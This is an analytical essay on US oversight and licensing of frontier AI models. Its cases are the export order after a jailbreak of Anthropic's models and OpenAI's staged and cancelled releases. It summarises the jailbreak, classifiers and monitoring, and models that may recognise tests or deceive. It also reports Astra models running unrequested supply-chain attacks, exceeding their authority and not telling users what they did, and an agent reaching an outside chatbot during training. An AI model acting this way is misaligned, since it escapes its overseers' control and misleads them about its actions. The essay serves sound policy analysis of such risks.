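The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules that apply to every company. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for particular exports. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which legally counts as an export to that person's country. Under the letter, if a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office typed a question to Mythos 5, that counted as an export to Canada.

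Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

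The department had not used either power in this way before. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department lacks that power today. The bill is weak evidence on its own, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to settle a doubt, but the department's opinions are stronger evidence. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

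Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June and asked whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

### The jailbreak and the repair

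The reason for the order emerged gradually. Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously.

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that recalling models for findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, because no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. That argument is strong if officials were demanding a model with no jailbreaks, but they published no standard,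 so outsiders can't tell whether they were.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the same flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found them, and that every model it tested could write the same attack code. These tests, which Anthropic ran itself, suggest that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but they can't rule out that the same jailbreak would have produced something worse on a harder target. Anthropic thinks it would not have. The company sets its safeguards to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believes the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin.

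Before the department lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests.

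Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It isn't clear what persuaded him. If it was the classifier, the order worked like a product recall that ended with a repair. If it was the promise of early access, he had used a compulsory power to obtain what the President's policy, announced ten days before the order, treated as voluntary.

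### Executive Order 14409

That policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Its review of new models focuses on their ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are building will be covered, and can help officials choose the trusted partners who get a model after the government's access period of up to 30 days. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The public might wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when the trusted partners get the model.

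The order's statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing applies only to the section on reviews, according to the text in the Federal Register. The statement left the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so Lutnick could demand a licence ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt officials had treated it unfairly in a review could not sue under the order.

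Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. The White House discussed them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others urged Trump in a letter to release the framework. Developers that haven't seen the framework can't plan for a review, even a voluntary one.

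### When a voluntary review works as a licence

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before this framework existed. Two White House offices asked it to release the model at first only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave access to around 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company gave officials the names of customers and the officials responded.

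In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It had agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

A voluntary review works as a licence if developers are afraid to go ahead without the government's agreement. Their fear depends on how much they think they would lose by refusing a request. Suppose officials ask Corvane to hold back a model for 14 days, and Corvane believes they may respond to a refusal with an export order lasting 18 days. If Corvane counts only lost days, it should agree when it thinks the chance of an order is above 78 per cent. If it fears an order lasting 180 days, a chance of 8 per cent is enough.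 Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice", and nobody knew on 12 June that the order would end after 18 days. The lack of an end date probably puts more pressure on other developers than the time Anthropic lost.

The 30 days of access under the executive order work like a notice period. The arrangement for GPT-5.6's customer list was closer to prior approval, because it had no published time limit and officials could keep a customer waiting by not answering.

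There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, though it received the request less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people before a full launch, so at least part of the wait overlapped with work it wanted to do anyway.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, is further from a licence because no official has to approve a model. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting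 without signing. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later, but that law would still create a duty to be audited rather than a licence.

### Five senators ask for rules

In early August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials about the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but complained that nobody could predict the decisions or check the standards behind them. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, includes the full letter.

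They asked what makes a model risky enough to restrict, which laws officials would rely on, and who decides. They wanted to know how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether developers with similar models would get similar treatment. They also asked about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and appeals. Finally, they asked what legal authority officials have to pressure a developer informally, by asking it to change a model and raising the prospect of export controls if it doesn't.

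MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that the senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. No reply appears to be public. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, and concluded that a proper review process needs a statute. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had similarly supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

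Advance notice alone might have removed most of the delay. If Lutnick had given Anthropic three weeks to fix the jailbreak before the order took effect, the company could have trained its classifier while customers went on using Fable 5. Officials would have had to accept the risk of leaving the flaw open for those three weeks. A law could let them skip the notice in emergencies, but it would have to define an emergency, and officials and Anthropic would probably have disagreed about whether this was one.

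### Did the order slow development?

The order delayed access to a finished model. It did not forbid training, and Anthropic could still use its other models. It could have slowed research most directly through the company's foreign employees, who could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence until 26 June. If the model made research 20 per cent faster than the older models did, and every researcher had lost it for those 14 days, the next generation would have arrived about 2.3 days later. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the order did not stop American staff from using the model.

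Anthropic does not appear to have published any estimate of the licence's effect on its research. Some of its technical staff had to build the classifier and meet officials instead of doing other work, and the company lost revenue from both models, but it could have used some of the idle computers for research. None of this suggests a large slowdown.

A similar order could do more damage if it applied to a model still in training. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the letter, a company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems. A laboratory with many foreign researchers would then lose part of its workforce, which would slow it far more than losing customers for a few weeks. But a company that learned to verify its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under such an order, which would shorten the delay to its public release.

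This one case shows that officials can get a popular model withdrawn within hours under existing law, at least until a court stops them, but it is a poor guide to how long a licensing authority would take. The department dropped the requirement and seems never to have granted Anthropic a licence, so the case gives no example of officials reviewing and deciding an application. The 18 days also depended on the problem being one that Anthropic could fix with a classifier. If officials had objected to something the model had learned, the company might have had to retrain it.

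There is also no good comparison. GPT-5.6 came out during the same weeks, but OpenAI was dealing with the same officials and knew what had happened to Anthropic, so its release doesn't show what would have happened without the order. The senators predicted that developers facing such uncertainty might delay releases or move resources away from frontier work. That could slow development more than the shutdown did, but the senators did not name a developer that had done either.

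## Who has to prove what

Officials never published what Anthropic had to show before they would lift the export controls on its models. A licensing law would have to settle this in advance, and "the burden of proof" covers several choices. The law would have to specify who must produce the evidence, who loses if the evidence leaves doubt, how strong the evidence has to be (the standard of proof), and what happens if officials run out of time (the default rule).

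Suppose Corvane applies to release a model that, in its tests, gave novices little help with making a biological weapon. A reviewer points out that the tests were written questions and that nobody has watched novices use the model in a laboratory. If Corvane must produce the evidence, officials can return the application until Corvane has paid for a laboratory study. If the authority must produce the evidence, officials have to run the study themselves or decide without one.

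Suppose nobody runs the study, and the officials agree that the model has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. The licensing decision then depends on both who bears the burden of proof and what standard of proof they must meet.

| What the law requires | Result for Corvane |
|---|---|
| Corvane must show that the model is more likely to be safe than not | Approval |
| Corvane must show that the model is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe | Refusal |
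| The authority must show that the model is more likely to be unsafe than not | Approval |
| The authority must show more than a 1 per cent chance that the model is unsafe | Refusal |

A law that puts the burden on developers can therefore be more lenient than one that puts it on the government. The second and fourth rules set the same threshold, so they differ only if the officials can't settle on a figure, perhaps because the tests conflict. In that case, Corvane loses under the second rule and wins under the fourth.

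None of this matters if the officials miss their deadline and the default rule lets Corvane go ahead. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation includes such a default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could release its model without penalty if the evaluation ran late. The centre could not block a release even if it finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Such a default also rewards developers for submitting huge, disorganised applications, so the time limit should start only when the application is complete. If the default instead makes the developer wait until officials decide, they have little reason to hurry.

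The Senate talks of September 2026 dealt with some of these choices and left others open. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, developers would have had to give the Commerce Secretary evidence, on request, that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" meant. Companies could have challenged a government block on a model in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Neither report explains who would lose if the judge was unsure. Anthropic's draft bill settles this, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model.

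### Two ways to be wrong

A licensing authority can err by approving a dangerous model or by refusing a safe one. Unless it gets better evidence, making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Drug trials have the same problem. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, explains that researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of finding that a useless drug works, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of missing one that does. Grieve calls these figures arbitrary because they don't take into account the consequences of each mistake. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) calls the unequal treatment of the two errors "illogical". Unequal error rates make sense if one mistake does more harm than the other, but the size of the gap should depend on those harms.

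Officials have personal reasons to fear approving a dangerous model more than refusing a safe one. If they approve a model that helps someone cause an epidemic, both the victims and the officials responsible can be identified. If they refuse a safe model, nobody may ever find out that it was safe, and the people it would have helped don't know that it would have helped them. Congress also tends to respond to disasters. It tightened drug law after Elixir Sulfanilamide and again after thalidomide, and Mark and Scher note that the aviation regulator, the FAA, was created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. An AI authority would therefore probably be stricter in practice than its rules required, which would add to the slowdown.

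The imbalance may be smaller for AI than for drugs. A patient who would have benefited from an unapproved drug rarely knows it, but a frontier developer knows which product officials are delaying and can complain to Congress and to millions of customers.

A lenient test also attracts bad applications. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows that if a drug trial costs *C* and approval is worth *R* to the company, testing a drug the company knows to be useless is profitable on average whenever the chance of passing by luck is above *C*/*R*. If an application cost Corvane $20 million and approval was worth $1 billion, Corvane could expect to profit from submitting a model it knew to be unsafe whenever the chance of approval was above 2 per cent. The paper recommends an error rate of about a quarter of this limit, which would be 0.5 per cent here. Heavy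 penalties for hiding known dangers would also reduce the temptation. The paper's recommendation would still allow a moderate share of wrong approvals, which is reasonable for drugs that merely don't work but not for a model that could kill thousands of people.

### How much risk is worth taking

A simple rule connects the two mistakes. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a safe model, *H* the harm from releasing an unsafe one, and *p* the chance that the model is unsafe. If refusing the model counts as zero, approval brings an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an expected harm of *pH*. The benefit is larger when

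*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the authority should approve any model that is more likely to be safe than not. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the limit on the probability of harm is 1 per cent. Corvane's model, at 5 per cent, fails because the expected harm is 4.95*B* and the expected benefit only 0.95*B*.

Suppose also that the best available evidence can never bring *p* below 5 per cent. Every application then fails, however careful the developer, and the licensing requirement amounts to a ban. Congress could create this ban by accident if it set a strict limit without first checking what developers could show.

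The authority may be able to avoid a refusal by reducing the possible harm. Suppose Corvane offers the model only to vetted customers, which halves the benefit but cuts the possible harm by 95 per cent. The limit rises to 9.2 per cent, so the same model passes. Anderljung and colleagues also favoured release with safeguards in many cases, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes schemes in which higher risk leads first to stronger precautions and then to refusal.

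The rule also shows why a developer shouldn't make this decision alone. If Corvane received the whole benefit but bore only a twentieth of the harm, it would gain on average from releasing any model with less than a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe.

The hard part is finding the numbers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that each company should run less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. It acknowledges that this is far higher than the FAA's limit for aircraft, a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Under the rule above, a 1 per cent limit would make sense only if human extinction were about 99 times as bad as one month of a company's AI development is good, which is very hard to defend.

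The AI Futures Project arrived at the figure differently. It assumed that AI development at full speed would carry a 75 per cent risk of AI taking over, and that the United States could reduce this to about 40 per cent on its own while staying ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month would together reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. The figure is therefore an estimate of what one country could achieve, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a level of risk the public should accept.

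### What waiting can teach

The rule so far compares approval today with permanent refusal, but an authority can also wait and decide later. *Metis AI* (2026) describes how the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. They called this "quasi-option value". The argument applies more strongly to published weights than to a service that the developer can switch off.

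Waiting is useful only if the findings could change the decision. Suppose the laboratory study would pass every safe model and catch 90 per cent of unsafe ones. If Corvane's model passed, the chance that it was unsafe would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit. If the study caught only half of unsafe models, a pass would leave the chance at 2.6 per cent, and officials would refuse the model whatever the result. The study would have to catch about 81 per cent of unsafe models to make approval possible.

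Delay also lowers the limit by reducing the benefit to customers. If they lost half the benefit, the limit would fall to 0.50 per cent, and Corvane's model, at 0.52 per cent after passing the better study, would fail. Customers lose as much from a month in a queue as from a month of testing, but officials learn nothing about the model while it waits unless research elsewhere happens to help.

Officials can also learn from a limited release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, finds that uncertainty can favour either waiting or paying for a trial that keeps the larger decision open. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by expanding a technology's use. Waiting postpones the benefits, while expansion may spread irreversible harm. They prove that, in their model, a regulator gets the best worst-case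 result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. An AI authority could apply this by letting Corvane serve 1,000 customers first, then 100,000, and halting the expansion if something went wrong. This would help with dangers that start small, but a single malicious customer might cause a catastrophe.

How much can be learned during a longer delay depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building better models. The developer must keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and finish within 30 months, 12 more than it would need at full speed. In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so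 the developer would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take at least 17.2 months, even with all its computing power on safety. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

In one plan in Gan's model, a developer does safety research first and then follows the normal course of development. Because computing power keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes,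 another version of the plan reduces that loss to 4.1 per cent. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off, but Congress can't use them to decide how long to wait.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

Corvane knows far more about its model than any official does, because it chose the training data and can test the model whenever it likes. This is a good reason to make Corvane produce the evidence, but not enough to justify refusing it a license when honest doubt remains. The stronger reason for refusing is that officials can reverse a wrong refusal the next year, but they can't undo an epidemic that a wrongly approved model helped cause.

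The two arguments also support each other. If doubt favoured Corvane, it would have a reason not to run the laboratory study, since a bad result could only hurt it. If doubt counts against Corvane, it has to run the study, but it would still have a reason to present the results favourably. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Officials would therefore need to be able to check the developer's evidence.

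*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this approach. A regulator would list the main dangers and set a risk limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to show that its activities keep the risk below every limit, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. By contrast, the voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

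The company could support its case with evidence about how the model behaves, how it works internally and how it was trained. One suggested test would require developers to distinguish deceptive models from honest ones that give identical answers, using only tools that examine what happens inside them. The regulator could also ask whether the company protects its weights, encourages staff to raise concerns and can respond quickly to an emergency.

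Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Under the decision rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 fits a harm about 100,000 times as large as the benefit. That is more plausible for a global catastrophe than the ratio implied by a 1 per cent limit. But Wasil and colleagues don't specify whether the limits apply to each model, each company or each year. If the 1 in 100,000 limit applied to each model, a hundred licensed models could together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

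Miotti (2023) argues in *Taking control* that the AI companies' own safety policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they let development continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. This is a fair criticism of relying on such tests, which can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. It is less fair to Anthropic's 2023 policy. As Wasil and colleagues point out, Anthropic also promised in that policy not to develop more dangerous models until it could protect them from most thieves. Anthropic made that promise voluntarily, but a licensing law could make such conditions compulsory.

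### Objections to the developer's burden

A licensing law could require a developer to show that its model is unlikely to cause a disaster, which would avoid critics' objection that nobody can prove it never will. Reactor designers, for example, have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A developer could likewise try to show that a novice with its model is hardly more likely to make a weapon than a novice without it.

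The objection is stronger against very strict limits. To be 95 per cent confident that something goes wrong in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. The developer could use a computer to put that many questions to a model, but could not run that many realistic laboratory trials, so it would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works. Miotti supports the developer's burden but concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", so a strict limit may amount to a ban until they learn how.

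Another objection is that delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a model that would have helped doctors find a treatment awaits approval. The decision rule should count such losses when weighing the benefit of release and the harm of waiting. Since officials have reasons to overlook them, the law could require the authority to publish an estimate of them with each refusal. They are a strong argument for fast reviews and for limited releases to the people who would gain most. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that putting the burden of proof on developers will encourage phased releases of this kind. But the losses from delay don't justify approving a model whose expected harm is five times its expected benefit.

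Officials who fear blame may also keep raising the standard, asking for one more study after every good result, so that a developer never knows when it has done enough. The list of requirements in *Certified Safe* would partly remedy this, because the regulator would set it before the final tests. The regulator would still need to add a requirement if a serious new danger appeared, but the law could make it explain why the new requirement couldn't wait for the next model.

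Standards may drift in the developers' favour as well. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure risk assessors to conclude that their models are safe, and warns that institutions that can resist this are difficult to build. A numerical limit in the law would make drift in either direction easier to see, though officials could still change the result by changing their estimate of *p*.

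## Whether developers can show that a model is safe

A strict limit on risk amounts to a ban if developers cannot show that their models meet it. Aviation and nuclear companies demonstrate safety with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so Congress or the licensing authority would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

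### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. Suppose Corvane wants to sell access to a model and has to show that the model can't give serious help with a biological weapon. "Serious help" is too vague to test, so Corvane makes a narrower claim, that the model raises a novice's chance of completing a set of harmless laboratory tasks by no more than 2 percentage points. The tasks require skills similar to those needed to make a biological weapon.

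The argument is that anyone making a weapon would need the skills that these harmless tasks test, so a model that barely helps with the tasks should barely help with dangerous ones. Officials should examine this step closely, because the model might help in some way the tasks don't cover, or might help trained biologists much more than novices.

Corvane tests the claim with a controlled trial, giving the model to 100 novices and withholding it from another 100. Ten people in each group succeed. With groups this small, the model could still raise the success rate by as much as 8 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, so the trial doesn't support the claim. To rule out an effect above 2 points, Corvane would need about 1,700 people in each group, assuming the success rates were again equal. It could add written tests and experts' attempts to get dangerous answers, but it would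 then have to explain how much weight it gives each.

The conditions describe the model that Corvane tested. Customers can use it only through Corvane's service, cannot retrain it, and have the same software tools as the novices in the trial. If Corvane later connects the model to better tools, the evidence no longer covers the model. An authority could copy these conditions into the licence.

Mark and Scher want approval regulation to require developers to present a safety case for release before development begins. At that point Corvane would have no model to give to novices. It could only submit a plan for what it will test and which results would make it stop.

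### Three reasons to believe a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups arguments that a model is safe by why a catastrophe is unlikely. The model may be unable to cause one, safeguards may prevent it, or the model may be trustworthy even though it could cause one. The paper adds a fourth category for much more powerful systems, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

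| Claim | What the developer tests | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Whether it can do hard tasks when testers try to get its best performance | Better tools or further training might bring out more |
| Safeguards hold | Whether anyone can get past the filters, or the model can escape its test environment unnoticed | Somebody may find a method the testers didn't try |
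| The model's behaviour can be trusted | Whether it lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions | It may behave differently outside the tests |

Current tests best support claims that a model lacks a capability, because a task usually has a result people can check. OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to have mature tests for biological and chemical capabilities, hacking and AI self-improvement, but it was still developing tests for whether a model could undermine safeguards or deliberately perform below its ability. A model's behaviour remains the weakest basis for claiming that it is safe. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning how well the model does what people intend.

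### When a model can do the dangerous thing

Developers of the strongest models are losing the ability to make the best-supported kind of safety claim. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

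A result of "at least 16 hours" is useful for judging whether AI is improving, but a safety case needs an upper limit on what the model can do. Once a model completes most of the hardest tasks in a test, the test no longer provides that limit, and officials have to wait for harder tasks or accept a different argument.

Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as having reached the company's "High" level of hacking capability, as a precaution. Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the next level, "Critical", and in early September it confirmed that Astra had. OpenAI can therefore no longer claim that Astra can't carry out serious cyberattacks, so the case for selling it has to rest on safeguards or the model's behaviour.

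Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is more mixed. The company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but it also concluded that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true, because a model can help a capable group without reaching that threshold. But a licensing authority might set a different threshold, and Anthropic's judgment that the model falls below its own would then do little to show that the model qualifies for a license.

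### Showing that safeguards hold

A developer can test a filter by attacking it, but it is harder to show that the filter will stop attacks nobody has tried. Anthropic reported a success rate of more than 99 per cent for its new classifier, but only against one known jailbreak. Even 99 per cent may not be enough against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Corvane would also have to show that it notices persistent attackers and cuts off their access early.

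Safeguards during training depend on people as well as software. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected its staff to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The response seems to have taken much longer than the company had planned. An authority should ask for records of real alerts and drills, since a written procedure doesn't show how quickly people will follow it.

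Claims about safeguards could still be the most practical basis for a training licence. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Officials could watch and repeat such an exercise, which would test whether the isolation holds, a much narrower question than whether the model can be trusted. However, the Hugging Face intrusion shows that a developer can badly misjudge how well its models are isolated.

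### Behaviour tests and models that recognise them

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work, which makes a good result much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that Corvane's model would deceive its users. Suppose also that an honest model always passes the test, while a deceptive one passes only if it recognises the test and behaves well. If a deceptive model would do so 80 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the officials' estimate only to about 17 per cent. If it would do so 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent.

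A licensing authority would therefore need to know how often a model recognises that it is being tested, as well as its test score. OpenAI has recommended that developers track how often this happens and set levels at which further progress would be blocked, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Recognition is hard to measure because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

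Developers can look for such signs in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this evidence may not remain available. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns that new designs could make models harder to understand. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and its research leaders agree that the whole industry needs to keep models open to monitoring. A licence could require developers to report design changes that make monitoring harder, because earlier safety cases may have relied on that monitoring.

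A bad test result is easier to interpret than a good one. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other organisations rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulation can't show how often this would happen in real work or with the filters on. It is still strong evidence against a claim that Astra reliably stays within its instructions, so OpenAI's case for release depends more heavily on its safeguards.

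### How much outsiders have checked

The British tests and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack are useful because the developer did not write the conclusions. But the developer usually decides what outsiders may see and publish. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI redacted some findings from a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", but excluded the designs of its models.

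On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six at Apollo will spend four months on its part. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Dividing the assessment this way is sensible because, even if a model recognised every test, the training data or the records of its internal use might still contain evidence of subversion.

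Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can state how the removals limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. The redactions would matter more to a licensing authority, because officials can't rely on a conclusion if they aren't allowed to see why the assessor reached it. The law would therefore need to give them the unredacted report.

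### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can stop a release, as they did in September when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

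The tests compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and found the newer model worse in two respects. They did not have to show that it was dangerous in absolute terms. Such comparisons are much easier than measuring the chance of a catastrophe, and an authority could require every new model to do at least as well as the last one. But this rule would not catch failings that the last model already had. GPT-6 Astra had done badly in the British simulation, and a successor that did equally badly would pass.

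OpenAI described the faults but apparently did not publish the scores or the pass mark, so it is unclear how demanding its standard was. Altman presented the decision as part of the normal course of business. The commercial loss may be modest. OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and try to correct the behaviour with more reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It lost a release and some months of work but did not have to repeat the most basic part of the training.

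### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar complications.

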